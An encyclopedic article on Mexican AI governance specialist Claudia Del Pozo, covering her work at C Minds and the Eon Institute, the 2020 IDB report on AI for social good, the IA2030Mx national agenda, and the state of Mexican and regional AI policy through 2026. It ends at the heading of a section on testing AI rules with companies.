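# Claudia Del Pozo's work on AI governance in Latin America

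## Claudia Del Pozo's career and her part in international AI discussions

Claudia Del Pozo is a Mexican specialist in AI governance, the laws, standards, institutions and voluntary practices that guide how people build and use AI. In 2016 she joined C Minds, a women-led innovation agency and think tank in Mexico, and since 2023 she has directed the Eon Institute, an independent think tank that grew out of it. She is known mainly for a 2020 report on AI for social good in Latin America and the Caribbean (AI that meets public needs such as health care or education, not only for profit), a national AI agenda that the Mexican coalition IA2030Mx produced, and trials in which companies in Mexico and Uruguay tested draft AI rules. She did most of this work with colleagues and partner organisations, so her individual contribution is often hard to identify.

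### From C Minds to the Eon Institute

Del Pozo graduated from Warwick Business School in the United Kingdom and once worked for IBM in Germany, according to WIRED en Español (2023), which hosted her as a conference speaker. By 2019 she was head of operations at C Minds, which has operated since 2012. Its founder, Constanza Gomez Mont, is an entrepreneur who works on emerging technologies and biodiversity conservation, according to her New America profile.

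During the COVID-19 pandemic the agency formally created the Eon Resilience Lab, with Del Pozo as its director. She told Antonio Gozain, in *Working Toward the Ethical, Responsible Use of AI* (2022), that the rapid move to digital services had made it more urgent to find new ways of meeting people's needs. The lab's staff studied AI as a tool for economic recovery, trained public officials, and spent much of 2022 on the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that Meta was then promoting. Biographies from the period credit Del Pozo with a plan for the future of work in the Mexican city of León, the introduction of an AI system in public education, and a practical AI ethics guide for Latin American startups. The only source for the claim that the guide was the first of its kind is her biography on Let's Talk AI, a podcast that interviewed her. In 2022 the Women in AI Awards gave her a special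 jury recognition for her role in Mexico's AI community.

In the summer of 2023 she launched the Eon Institute, which the Wilson Center's *Claudia del Pozo* biography describes as an "independent spin-out" of the area she had run at C Minds. She continued as a senior consultant to C Minds, and in September 2023 the WIRED conference page listed her as both director of the lab and chief executive of the institute. The lab's work before that summer was C Minds work under her direction, even where later biographies mention it alongside the Eon Institute.

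The new institute and one of its partners, the Wilson Center, a policy research organisation in Washington, ran a conference in Mexico City on AI in farming, health care and finance. According to the programme in the Wilson Center's *AI Governance in Latin America*, Del Pozo gave opening remarks and moderated the finance panel, and her colleague Daniela Rojas moderated the agriculture panel. The Wilson Center's 2024 blog post *Mexico's Bet on Artificial Intelligence* covers the same three industries. In farming, it describes limited information about the sector's needs, little training and weak digital infrastructure. It reports that health institutions that liked the technology were waiting for clear guidance on the rules before adopting it, and that banks and other financial firms had adopted less AI than observers expected. The post appears under Del Pozo's name but is also listed in the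 Wilson Center's *Daniela Rojas Arroyo* profile, so it is probably joint work.

### What the organisations produce, and for whom

A think tank of this kind can gather evidence, run a small trial, and give the results to people who have the power to make rules, but it cannot make rules itself. The A+ Alliance's *Claudia Del Pozo*, her entry in a directory of specialists, describes the lab's method as research and pilot projects that end in public policy recommendations. Training officials is part of the same work, since a ministry that does not understand a recommendation is unlikely to act on it.

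C Minds gets some of its work by bidding for contracts through tenders. Del Pozo told Gozain that clients also often come back after a contract ends, wanting to design a new project together. The partners that C Minds lists for the lab include the German development agency GIZ, Mexico's foreign ministry, Uruguay's digital government and data protection authorities, and Meta. Meta runs products that any privacy or transparency rule would cover, and it took part in projects meant to produce recommendations about such rules. Its involvement does not make the recommendations wrong, and it is hard to test a rule on companies without their participation. But C Minds does not say how much each partner contributed, so readers cannot judge how much the work depended on any of them.

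Del Pozo's account of the market may explain the makeup of the list. She told Gozain that companies tend to treat ethical safeguards as an extra expense and usually have other priorities. If she is right, few ordinary firms will pay for such work, and a think tank has to look to governments, development agencies and a handful of very large companies with a stake in future regulation.

The recommendations can end up in three kinds of document. Voluntary guidance, such as the ethics guide for startups, describes good practice for companies, which face no penalty for ignoring it. A national strategy sets out a government's goals, and a good one also names the ministries responsible and funds them. It guides the state's own conduct and creates no duties for private firms. A binding law creates duties for firms that an authority or a court can enforce.

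Del Pozo told Gozain that C Minds wrote Mexico's national AI strategy in 2019 with the British Embassy and Oxford Insights, a consultancy. In its slides, Secihti, the Mexican science ministry, dates the launch to 2018 and calls the strategy the first in Latin America. The ministry also reports, citing UNESCO, that Mexico had no national AI strategy by 2024, and Del Pozo said the same that year. Mexico could have launched a strategy and later had none, because a strategy lasts only as long as a government carries it out. Over roughly the same years, Mexico fell from 22nd to 68th in Oxford Insights' ranking of how ready governments are to use AI, a drop that the Wilson Center post links to the missing strategy. That link is plausible but unproven, because a country's rank can also change when other countries improve or the method changes.

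Legislation has moved even more slowly. In February 2026 Senator Karina Ruiz, of the governing party Morena, introduced a bill for a national AI law, the Senado de la República's *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). Her reasons include biased algorithms and failures of responsibility and transparency in public bodies. The bill has no legal force unless Congress passes it. Very few such bills in Latin America had become law by 2025, though Diego Alvarez, an Ecuadorian data protection specialist, told a conference that year that hundreds were under discussion, as Andrews reported in *Latin America unlikely to see EU-style AI regulation, practitioners say*.

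### Her views on regulation

Del Pozo's early questions were economic. In slides for a 2019 talk, *Inteligencia Artificial, Modelos de Negocio y Comercio Internacional*, she asked what AI meant for developing countries, for Latin America and for Mexico. She also asked what productivity is and what value human beings have in society. She reported that more than 25% of companies had built AI into their processes and services and that 46% had at least one pilot project, but she didn't name the country or the survey. She listed two more figures, 50% of GDP and 25% with a computer, under a heading about including every productive sector. She seems to have meant that small firms produce half of Mexico's output while only a quarter of them own a computer, though the slides are too terse to be sure. That reading fits her call for a policy to help small and medium-sized firms go digital. She also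 called for an agenda for ethical questions.

By the 2022 interview, she was talking mostly about rules. She gave an example from health care, where she saw the most progress in AI for social impact. Many companies offer free services in rural communities, she said, but some sell users' data to third parties without the users' knowledge or consent. She wanted legal frameworks to protect individual rights, and argued that they would also help business because people are more likely to use products they trust.

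She was warier of bans. She called the EU AI Act, then still a proposal, an excellent first approach, but reported criticisms that regulators find it hard to predict which uses will prove risky and that the text prohibited "black-box" algorithms, whose inner workings people cannot readily follow. She pointed out that some of these algorithms may give more accurate results than a human. She thought it "too soon" to ban them in all cases and preferred to decide case by case. Her description of the law does not match the version the EU adopted in 2024, which prohibits particular uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and contains no general ban on opaque models.

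In October 2024, Del Pozo placed regulation first among the governance tools Mexico needed, in a piece on Microsoft's plan to invest $1.3 billion in the country over three years. She wrote it with Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, for a newsletter discussion, *What Is the Future of Mexico's Tech Investments?*, by Mezura-Montes, González Fernández and colleagues. They expected Mexico to gain, but thought that how much of the gain reached society would depend on public policy, namely education, training, and rules that make AI applications legitimate, transparent and accountable when something goes wrong. They also raised concerns about water, since one data centre was being built in Querétaro, where water is scarce. Other contributors to the discussion also worried about the environment and the lack of a plan.

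Her case for diverse perspectives is less clear. In a summary of the Let's Talk AI episode, from her time at the lab, the host mentions transparency and explainability: telling people that an AI system is in use and how it works, and giving understandable reasons for its outputs. The host also mentions a "social approach" to AI governance and the need for diverse perspectives, but does not rank her priorities for the region or explain her reasons. An earlier podcast hosted by Rohit Adlakha, *C-suite lessons in AI fairness and explainability with C Minds* (2021), is a little more specific. It covers how women leaders and people trained in the humanities can work with technologists to produce fairer outcomes.

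The latest dated record of Del Pozo speaking about AI policy is a conversation on 6 February 2025 for the Baker Institute's *Mexico's Artificial Intelligence Future Pt. 1* (2025). She and her fellow guest, Alejandro Dabdoub, discussed the barriers to responsible AI and AI's effects on workers. President Claudia Sheinbaum had by then created an agency for digital transformation.

### Latin America's voice abroad

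Del Pozo has described the region as a contributor to the international debate. She told Gozain that C Minds wanted to keep supplying information "to the international and local conversations on the ethical use of technologies". This is a modest ambition, different from the stronger complaint others make that Latin America has no voice at all.

Del Pozo's Wilson Center biography describes her as a member of the United Kingdom's Emerging Technologies Advisory Council in Mexico and a past participant in "a multi-party consultation on AI governance for the EU AI Act". Her part in both is hard to assess because the biography does not give dates, describe her advice or say whether anyone took it.

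Her third role is better documented. On 18 and 19 September 2024 she attended a seminar in Redwood City, California, on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can handle many different tasks. The organisers were the United States and French Pacific committees of the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC), which suggests policy priorities to APEC, the region's intergovernmental trade forum. The seminar was an official partner event of the AI Action Summit that France held in Paris in February 2025. According to PECC's report, *Responsible Adoption of General-Purpose AI*, the discussions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. The convenors drafted the policy ideas before the seminar and revised them afterwards, and they warn readers not to assume that any participant supports a particular idea. Her name on the participant list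 therefore doesn't show what she argued.

The meeting's participant list has just over 70 names, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft and officials from Japan, Singapore and the United States. Del Pozo and the consuls general of Peru and Colombia are the only three people listed under a Latin American institution.

Being present in international AI discussions is easier than having influence, which would mean that a rule or agreement came out differently because someone from the region had argued for it. The region's governments have been working on being present. In October 2023, senior officials from across Latin America and the Caribbean met in Chile and agreed the Santiago Declaration, which includes a proposal for an intergovernmental council on AI and a commitment to rules that suit the region's circumstances. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published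 an article describing the declaration as a move towards "active influence". The third ministerial summit in the series took place in Santo Domingo in June 2026, as Globethics reported in *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

There is much less evidence of influence. TEDIC, a digital rights group in Paraguay, argues in its account of recent summits, *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, that Latin America is still excluded from the forums where others set the rules. Its evidence is that civil society groups had no seat in the negotiations at the 2025 Paris summit or the 2026 India summit. This supports a narrower conclusion than TEDIC's, since governments can negotiate without those groups. But TEDIC adds that neither summit's declaration binds states, so even a government that took part would have gained little it could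 enforce. A commentary in Latinoamérica21 argues that the region imports standards written for very different societies, and that these can do harm when local institutions apply them unchanged.

Patterns of legal borrowing support that second argument. Deslandes found in *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that Chile's AI bill is one of several in the region that draw on the EU model, and there is no comparable case of European legislators borrowing from Chile. Chile has also tried a different route, leading the February 2026 launch of Latam-GPT, an open-source language model trained on Latin American data. Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, called it "strategic and urgent" for the region to take part in developing AI.

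## The 2020 report on AI for social good in Latin America and the Caribbean

The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which finances development projects in Latin America and the Caribbean, wanted to document more of what people there are doing with AI. Its survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good in Latin America and the Caribbean*, is dated 30 May 2020 and has four authors: Constanza Gómez Mont, Del Pozo, Cristina Martínez Pinto and Ana Victoria Martín del Campo Alcocer. It combines a regional overview with "snapshots" of twelve countries. The bank's record does not list each author's contribution, so nobody can credit Del Pozo alone with a particular finding.

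### Why the bank wanted a survey

The report was an early product of fAIr LAC, an initiative that the bank created in 2019 to promote responsible use of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean. C Minds worked with the bank on the design, and a group of regional experts contributed. IDB's *fAIr LAC* (2020), a technical note from January 2020, set out the plan. The bank wanted to improve social services, mainly in education, health, social protection and employment, and to reduce the region's inequalities. It planned to run pilot projects and develop tools for ethical evaluation, and it said that it hoped to influence public policy.

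*The IDB is bringing responsible and ethical AI to Latin America*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that part of the reasoning was a fear of falling behind. It cites a 2017 estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, and says 5.4% of that sum would go to Latin America. This is probably a misreading, because the figures beside it, up to 26% for China and 14.5% for North America, are increases in each economy's own GDP, and the 5.4% appears to be one too. On either reading, Latin America is well behind both.

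The rest of the reasoning was about need. Of the 64 million people in Latin America with a diabetes diagnosis, 35%, or about 22 million, have never seen an ophthalmologist. Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices anything, and software can look for that damage in photographs of the eye. A clinic with a camera could therefore identify the patients who most need a specialist, even if the nearest one is far away. The article also reports that more than 22% of people aged 18 to 24 drop out before finishing high school. The case for AI is less direct here, because a model may predict which pupils are likely to leave, but the prediction is only useful if the school can do something to help them.

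fAIr LAC planned technical guidelines on the ways such systems go wrong. One of the problems on its list is class imbalance, which arises when the thing a model should detect is rare. If two patients in a hundred have a disease, a model that calls everyone healthy is right 98% of the time and finds nobody. Another is external validity, or whether a model works outside the setting that produced its data. Software trained on patients at a hospital in the capital may do badly in a mountain village, where people are older, say, or the camera is cheaper.

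Before a bank pays for pilot projects, a survey can show it which problems already have projects and help it find people to work with. In its abstract for the report, the bank calls documenting progress and use cases one of the initiative's first steps. Gómez Mont and colleagues also wanted to inform discussion of how AI could support the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations targets on matters such as poverty, health and education.

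This background limits how far readers can rely on the report. C Minds had helped design the initiative that the report served, and Gómez Mont and Del Pozo both worked there, so they were not independent judges of whether the bank should promote AI. Their account may still be accurate, and they probably knew the region's projects better than most people. But use cases are weak evidence of benefit, whoever collects them. The people who know most about a young project are usually running it and have reasons to describe it favorably, and projects that failed quietly are harder to find. A use case can show that a project existed and what it was for, but showing that the project helped requires a comparison, for instance between villages that had the service and similar villages that did not.

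The report's country snapshots are also now a historical record, because it was finished in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

### What counts as social good

In the bank's abstract, projects for social good respond to "identified public issues". This criterion depends on the problem a system addresses, regardless of who runs it or whether anyone makes money from it, so a private company can qualify as easily as a ministry.

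Purpose alone is a weak filter, though, because the Sustainable Development Goals include economic growth, and almost any business can claim to contribute to that. In the same abstract, the bank also calls for ethical and responsible adoption, minimum standards for data and models, and reducing inequality. A stricter test based on these commitments would also check whether people agreed to the use of their data, whether the organisation earns its money in a way that fits its stated purpose, and whether anyone has measured the benefit.

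Del Pozo's example of free rural health services that secretly sell users' data is a good case to try this on. She told Gozain that offering such care free was "a very noble endeavor", but asked whether the business model matched it. She named no company, so the example is best read as describing a type of service.

Such a service meets the test of purpose, since bringing care to rural areas is a long-standing problem, but by her own description it fails on consent. A consent form would not entirely fix this, because a patient who has to sign before seeing anyone has little real choice if the free service is the only care within a day's travel. Consent would mean more if the company also treated people who refused.

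The business model is harder to judge. If data buyers fund a free clinic, the company has a reason to collect more data than treatment requires and no financial reason to care whether patients recover. A contract with a health ministry that paid for results would fit the purpose better. But a ban on all data sales might close some of these services, and patients with no alternative would lose their care. This is the best argument for tolerating the sales, but it doesn't justify hiding them from patients.

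Del Pozo gave no results showing the service's benefits, and a count of consultations would not be enough to measure them. An evaluator would want to know how many illnesses patients avoided because the service caught them, and what the buyers did with the data. An insurer that learned diabetes was common in one village could raise prices for everyone there, including people who had never used the service.

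The service has a good purpose but no consent, a doubtful business model and an unknown benefit. A survey that sorted projects by purpose alone would include it without mentioning these problems. Whether it counts as social good depends on whether a strong result on one criterion can make up for failure on another. If it can, enough medical benefit could outweigh a secret sale. But the bank refers to minimum standards, which fits better with treating consent as a condition that a project must meet however well it does on other criteria.

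### The case for rights instead of ethics

Two months before the report's date, the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales published a chapter by María Paz Canales on automated decisions in the region. *What Do We Talk About When We Talk About AI?* (Canales, 2020) argued that "ethics is not enough". She was commenting on the fAIr LAC initiative, because the survey had not yet come out, but most of her argument applies to AI for social good in general.

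Canales writes that most of what governments in the region announced as AI was more modest software that automated a decision or helped an official make one. She thinks such systems deserve scrutiny whatever they are called, because they still affect people's lives. She also distinguishes between spending public money more efficiently and securing people's rights, two aims that public bodies do not always consider together when they adopt technology. The aims are compatible, but achieving one does not guarantee the other. For example, a welfare office that used software to reject claims faster would save money but might leave more eligible families without support.

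Canales also objects that records from an unequal society reflect its discrimination, and that a system that learns from them repeats it in future decisions. fAIr LAC's guidelines on bias dealt with part of this problem. But a carefully built model can still serve a purpose that the people affected never had a chance to discuss, and Canales wants that discussion to come first.

Del Pozo is most concerned about systems that the state applies to people who cannot refuse them. Her examples are Alerta Niñez in Chile, which she links to access to social protection, Prometea in Argentina, used in judicial disputes, and Prisma, which Colombian prosecutors used to try to predict reoffending. She argues that people subject to such systems need a way to appeal and obtain redress, which a voluntary code does not provide. Data protection law does not solve the problem either, partly because some harms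 fall on whole groups. In early 2020 that law was also patchy. By her account, Bolivia and Ecuador had no data protection framework and Chile's authority lacked the powers to supervise private organisations properly, so a company like the one in her example might have faced few consequences in any of the three countries.

Canales writes that fAIr LAC's focus on ethics and privacy "falls short", but that the initiative has "enormous potential" to produce concrete guidelines for evaluating public projects. Her position is closer to the bank's than her slogan suggests, since the bank's plans included regulatory frameworks as well as self-regulation and self-assessment. They differ over which safeguards to rely on most. Self-assessment would leave the rural health company to report on a practice that it profits from. Canales wants public and private decision-makers, and the international agencies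 that finance such technology, including the IDB, to assess how a system affects people's rights.

In her chapter, she makes a strong case for safeguards but doesn't show how much damage their absence had done. She gives no error rates for the three systems and describes no individual harmed by them. Rights assessments can also become a formality if the ministry that wants a system writes them.

Canales is more specific about who took part in making national policy. Uruguay consulted companies, academics, technical experts and civil society in four stages between April and June 2019, and she praises the openness of the process. In her view, Mexico did not hold an inclusive debate, as only 3% of the 1,585 participants in its one-month national survey in 2018 came from the social sector.

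### What has changed since 2020

The best current picture of the region comes from the Latin American AI Index (ILIA), which Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence prepares with ECLAC, the United Nations economic commission for the region (ECLAC, *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025*, 2025). The fourth edition came out on 20 October 2026. It gives 20 countries scores out of 100, based on 126 indicators (Belaich, *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran la región en inteligencia artificial*, 2026). The indicators cover conditions such as infrastructure and skills, as well as research, adoption and governance. The index doesn't continue the 2020 snapshots, so comparing the two can't measure progress.

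Even so, national AI strategies have clearly become more common. In March 2020, Canales named five countries that were developing or starting to carry out one. By October 2026, 17 of the 20 countries in the index (85%) had one, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026). Only Brazil and Colombia had budgeted for theirs. Corvalán (2026) likewise reported in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* that strategies were moving faster than their funding.

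Uruguay still scores well above Mexico. Chile leads the 2026 index with 71.4 points, followed by Brazil with 68.4 and Uruguay with 67, while Mexico comes eighth with 52. Uruguay also has the highest business adoption among small, medium and large firms alike. El Imparcial's *México se posiciona en el octavo lugar de inteligencia artificial* (2026) attributes Mexico's place in the middle "adopter" group to weaknesses in research, technical development and professional training. The scores don't establish whether Uruguay's open consultation contributed to the gap, and the two countries differ in size and much else. Mexico does well on some measures. In the previous edition, ILIA (2025), it came second to Chile for data availability, while 15 of the 19 countries then covered scored below 50. Mexico now also has a National AI Plan, but El Economista's *México tiene una política de IA, pero está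 rezagada* (2026) reported that the government has only begun to carry it out.

Computing power is very unevenly spread. Brazil has 92% of the region's processing capacity, according to El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026), and Mexico has about 2% of the specialised chips identified there, according to El Economista's *América Latina quiere desarrollar IA propia* (2026). Germany's capacity is 29 times larger than Brazil's. The shortage may be less of an obstacle to social projects, such as reading eye photographs in a clinic, than to training large models in the region. Raúl Katz, a telecommunications specialist who spoke at the launch, thought the region had enough infrastructure to run the AI services it is likely to need until about 2030.

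Access to technology is a more immediate problem for the kind of projects the 2020 report covered. TeleSemana reported that 27.6% of large firms in the region had adopted AI, against 12.8% of medium-sized firms and 6.8% of small ones. Mobile networks reach 95% of the population, but only 80% of people use the internet. A fixed broadband connection costs on average 4.7% of monthly income per person, and in 85% of the countries the price is above the recommended ceiling of 2%. The people offline probably include many of the rural patients whom a digital health service would most need to reach.

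## The IA2030Mx coalition and Mexico's national AI agenda

In March 2018, Mexico became the first country in Latin America to launch a national AI strategy, ahead of every country that now ranks above it. Two documents with similar names followed: an agenda from the IA2030Mx coalition in 2020, which Del Pozo managed, and a proposal from the National Alliance for AI (ANIA) in 2024. Even officials mix them up. Slides from the science ministry, Secihti, abbreviate the 2020 agenda as ANIA, although the alliance did not exist until 2023.

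| Document | Date | Who produced it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico's AI Strategy (IA-MX) | March 2018 | Office of the President, under Enrique Peña Nieto | Government strategy, dormant after he left office |
| Mexican National AI Agenda | September 2020 | IA2030Mx, a coalition of companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies | Proposal without formal government adoption |
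| Proposed National AI Agenda for Mexico 2024–2030 | 2024 | ANIA, an alliance that a senator launched | Proposal to the government that took office in October 2024 |

### The 2018 strategy

The strategy grew out of the report *Towards an Artificial Intelligence Strategy in Mexico*. The British and Mexican governments commissioned it through the UK's Prosperity Fund, and C Minds and Oxford Insights wrote it, drawing on the views of more than 80 Mexican specialists. Zapata and Gomez-Mont (2020), who led the work, give the fullest account in *Mexico*. They cite an estimate that automation could affect 9.8 million Mexican jobs, 19% of the total, within 15 years.

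C Minds and Oxford Insights wanted schools to teach coding early and the state to support postgraduate fellowships in AI. They also asked the government to release its data in formats that AI systems can use, and proposed codes of practice for ethical questions.

The strategy the Office of the President launched the same month was mostly a plan for making a policy. According to Zapata and Gomez-Mont, the government would create an AI sub-commission with members from industry, universities and civil society, find out how industry used AI, and put the report's longer-term recommendations to public consultation. It would also promote Mexico in forums such as the OECD and the G20, and work towards an official policy that could survive a change of president.

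Del Pozo's date of 2019 for the strategy is probably a mistake. The partners she named, the British Embassy and Oxford Insights, match those of the report behind the strategy, and *Proposición con punto de acuerdo* (Lagunes Soto Ruíz, 2023) dates that report's launch to 21 March 2018. The coalition started drafting its own agenda at the end of 2019, and advisers to the IFT, then the telecoms regulator, also date a strategy led by civil society to that year, so she may have merged the two projects. Her description of C Minds as an author of the strategy is also slightly imprecise, since the agency co-wrote the report but the Office of the President issued the strategy.

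Peña Nieto left office in December 2018. Officials who had worked on the strategy said much of the country's digital government work then stopped, according to the OECD's *LAC Artificial Intelligence strategies*. *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (2024), by Ricaurte, Cortés and seven other Mexican specialists, argues that a strategy launched so late in a presidency had no chance of succeeding. The specialists had to work from a saved copy of the strategy because they could no longer find it on any official website.

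### How the coalition made its agenda

C Minds and other institutions from industry, government, universities and civil society founded IA2030Mx in 2018 to advance the strategy's aims. The OECD counts nine founders, while Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the coalition started with ten institutions and grew to more than 110.

One of its first acts was a national public consultation. This is probably the one-month survey whose narrow reach Canales criticised, with only about 48 participants from the social sector. The results persuaded the coalition to write something more comprehensive than the 2018 strategy, and by the end of 2019 it had begun to set up six working groups, with C Minds as chair:

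- ethics
- governance, government and public services
- research and development
- skills, capacities and education
- data, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity
- Mexicans abroad

The first five closely follow the five areas of the report that C Minds had co-written two years earlier, with cybersecurity added. The organisers' outline survived almost intact, though participants may have changed much of the content. The 2018 report's proposals on coding, fellowships, public data and codes of practice were therefore the natural starting point for the groups. The coalition published its agenda in September 2020, during the pandemic and less than a year after the groups began. Its stated aims were to make companies more competitive, reduce inequality, and lay ethical foundations for the development and use of AI.

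Del Pozo's Wilson Center biography states only that she "managed" the agenda. As the agency's head of operations, she probably coordinated the groups and helped them produce a single text. Managing a document with so many contributors is different from writing it, so its positions are not necessarily hers.

In its regional review, the OECD wrote that it was unclear whether the government had ever adopted the agenda, and that Mexican officials had not clarified the matter when asked. Anyone relying on the agenda's entry in the OECD's international policy database, *Mexican National AI Agenda*, would nevertheless take it for a working government strategy. The entry gives 2018 as the starting year, lists the five actions of the government's strategy as the agenda's objectives, and names ANIA among the bodies responsible for carrying it out. It describes the agenda as "active", with a budget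 of €120,000 a year, which might pay for a small secretariat but not for a national programme. The coalition's board monitors progress, and the results of its evaluation are not public.

### Why it did not become policy

Ricaurte and colleagues call the agenda a relevant exercise in consultation and explain why the state did not adopt it. It had little support inside government, where the head of one unit in the economy ministry backed it and the foreign ministry contributed. No public body took responsibility for carrying it out over the long term. The coalition also did not produce an action plan that named the responsible institutions, identified public funding and provided for monitoring.

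These are largely the same problem, which is that no one in government was responsible for the agenda. But giving an office that responsibility is not enough if the office can be closed. In 2019 the communications ministry ran its own discussions on AI and published conclusions calling for a roadmap, better infrastructure and a suitable legal framework. Ricaurte and colleagues report that nobody followed up on the conclusions after the responsible office closed in August 2020.

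They also mention that funding from the British Embassy led several people to question whether a foreign-funded national strategy was legitimate. The funding probably made the agenda easier to dismiss, particularly for a new government with no stake in its predecessor's plans, but it isn't evidence that British officials shaped the recommendations.

By May 2023, Senator Lagunes Soto Ruíz was asking the government what had become of the 2018 strategy. She conceded in her motion that Mexico's early work had not turned into a government-wide policy. She also listed several advances since 2018, including a data protection law that she dated to 2020, but her own footnote dates it to 2010, so it can't have resulted from the strategy. She shows that the other advances came after the strategy, but not that it caused them.

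Flores, in *Creating a national lead agency for artificial intelligence*, credits the coalition with advancing research, international collaboration and training, but gives no figures and names no projects. She also describes an October 2023 bill to create a Mexican AI agency, which would have had a 14-member board headed by the president and written a national strategy. In her view, government austerity was keeping Mexico a user of foreign technology, which suggests that even a new agency would have struggled without money.

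### The alliance's 2024 proposal

Lagunes launched ANIA in the Senate in April 2023. That year it held working sessions on six subjects, including rights, labour markets, cybersecurity and infrastructure, and in 2024 it published a proposed agenda for the next government. *ANIA Mexico Use Case* (González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto, 2024) reports that the agenda contains 8 policy recommendations and 56 actions. Martínez Pinto was one of Del Pozo's co-authors on the 2020 regional survey. Del Pozo's own biography mentions the coalition's agenda but no role in ANIA's.

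ANIA wanted the government to build AI into its National Development Plan and digital strategy, teach it at every level of education, and spend more on research. It also proposed centres of excellence and controlled spaces for testing new cybersecurity tools. Robles Belmont and Sued (2026) object in *Imaginarios de la Inteligencia Artificial en México* that this leaves the state too small a role. On their reading, ANIA expects private investors to provide large-scale computing and relies more on public awareness than on regulation to deal with risky uses. It would monitor data centres' environmental impact without restricting them where water is scarce, which was one of Del Pozo's worries about Querétaro.

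Robles Belmont and Sued compare the proposal with two OECD papers. One is specifically about building national computing capacity, so a general agenda would look weak on hardware beside it. Their point about regulation is stronger, because the other paper covers AI's risks and benefits as a whole and gives the state a clear role in preventing dangerous uses.

### Who took part

Ricaurte and colleagues' more basic complaint is that the people most exposed to harm from AI, including Indigenous peoples, people with disabilities, migrants and platform workers, had little say in any of these documents. They found that the coalition's work involved few human rights specialists and few organisations representing people whose rights AI might violate. ANIA's sessions drew many people from industry and universities, but Ricaurte and colleagues thought the sessions still did not represent the groups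 at greatest risk of discrimination.

This matters because a welfare system can fail in ways its designers do not notice. For example, a deaf applicant may find that the only way to appeal is by telephone. If such people do not help write an agenda, it may still contain sound principles on fairness, but its writers are less likely to know which failures to look for first.

Zapata and Gomez-Mont came closest to answering the criticism in 2020, before it was made. They described the coalition's work as bottom-up, and advised other governments to keep participation open and put human rights at the centre of a strategy. They could also point to more than 110 participating institutions. That number is impressive, but it does not show whom the institutions represent, and the survey's low turnout from the social sector suggests that the complaint is justified. A participant from a company or university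 may be Indigenous or disabled, but would not normally be speaking for a community.

Ricaurte and colleagues are themselves a small group of experts. Several had served as Mexico's nominees to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, and the rest belonged to a feminist research network. They present their text as a working paper to start a wider process, and say that affected groups should join every discussion, not just those that organisers think concern them.

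### Del Pozo's work on Mexico since 2023

Del Pozo returned to Mexico's lack of an AI strategy at the Eon Institute. *Mexico's Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 post on her Wilson Center profile, links the country's fall in the readiness ranking to the lack of a strategy and reports that efforts to write a new one had stalled. The obstacles it lists include too little government support for farming and worries about privacy and bias in health care.

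The post is nonetheless optimistic, citing a forecast by the consultancy KPMG that more than half of Mexican companies would be using AI within three years. That forecast now looks ambitious compared with TeleSemana's 2026 adoption figures, although those cover all of Latin America and definitions of AI use vary between surveys.

The Wilson Center programme for the conference behind the post lists nine panellists, all from companies or industry groups, including the berry company Driscoll's and the fintech association. They were well placed to explain why firms were slow to adopt AI. Farm workers, patients and borrowers might have raised different problems, such as how to challenge an automated refusal of credit.

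In a podcast Del Pozo recorded for the Baker Institute in February 2025, the hosts framed the discussion around whether the new government would provide enough resources, had the right team, and could manage partnerships with universities, companies and foreign organisations. These questions concern weaknesses similar to those that had caused the earlier plans to fail.

The institute also studied the use of generative AI in the 2024 elections that brought Claudia Sheinbaum to power. Its partner was the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, which summarized the study in *AI and it's influence in Mexico's 2024 elections*. The researchers described the political context and documented cases of deepfake videos, manipulated audio and social media bots. They found that people had made only limited use of generative AI to manipulate the vote, and concluded that it had not decided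 the outcome. They also found that people had used it for financial fraud and gender-based political violence.

The conclusion about the outcome is easy to accept, because Sheinbaum won by more than 30 percentage points. But a collection of cases cannot show how many voters saw a fake or changed their minds, and it excludes fakes that nobody detected. A local race decided by a few hundred votes would be a harder test of the conclusion. The findings on fraud and abuse matter regardless of the result, since a woman who leaves politics after someone circulates a fake sexual video of her is harmed even if no votes change.

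The institute and the foundation recommended labels on AI-generated content, better digital literacy, and cooperation between sectors against disinformation. Labels would help when honest campaigns use AI to make advertisements, but they would do much less about fraudsters, who have a strong incentive to omit them. Platforms and authorities would therefore still need a way to find and remove fakes quickly.

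### Mexican AI policy at the end of 2026

Mexico now has more of the institutions that the earlier plans lacked. The OECD's *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030* describes the main task of Sheinbaum's Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications as moving government procedures online. The agency also works on AI. In January 2026 it held a forum with the science ministry, where the organisers presented a declaration on ethics and good practice. One session dealt with social rights and the risk that AI would reproduce inequality (Secihti, 2026).

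The National AI Plan is the kind of document Del Pozo and others had said was missing, but it is at an early stage and had no budget as of October.

Progress on the government's technical projects has been uneven. The opinion column *Mexico 2025 Generous AI Promises Few Finished Products* (Mexico Business News, 2025) pointed out that a national AI laboratory promised for October 2025 had not appeared, and that the government had presented a language model called KAL without code or test results. The column also covered Coatlicue, a national supercomputer due for construction in 2026. In July 2026, Secihti (2026) still described it as under development, alongside a national computing cluster for AI.

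The coalition's agenda included ethics, skills and infrastructure, but this overlap is weak evidence of its influence because the OECD found much the same subjects in national strategies across the region. Stronger evidence would be a minister or an official text crediting the agenda, or a distinctive proposal carried over from the agenda into an official document.

Ricaurte and colleagues counted 43 AI initiatives that members of Congress had introduced by August 2024, but Mexico still had no specific instrument for governing AI. Senator Ruiz's 2026 bill would create one if Congress passed it.

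## Testing AI rules with companies in Mexico and Uruguay

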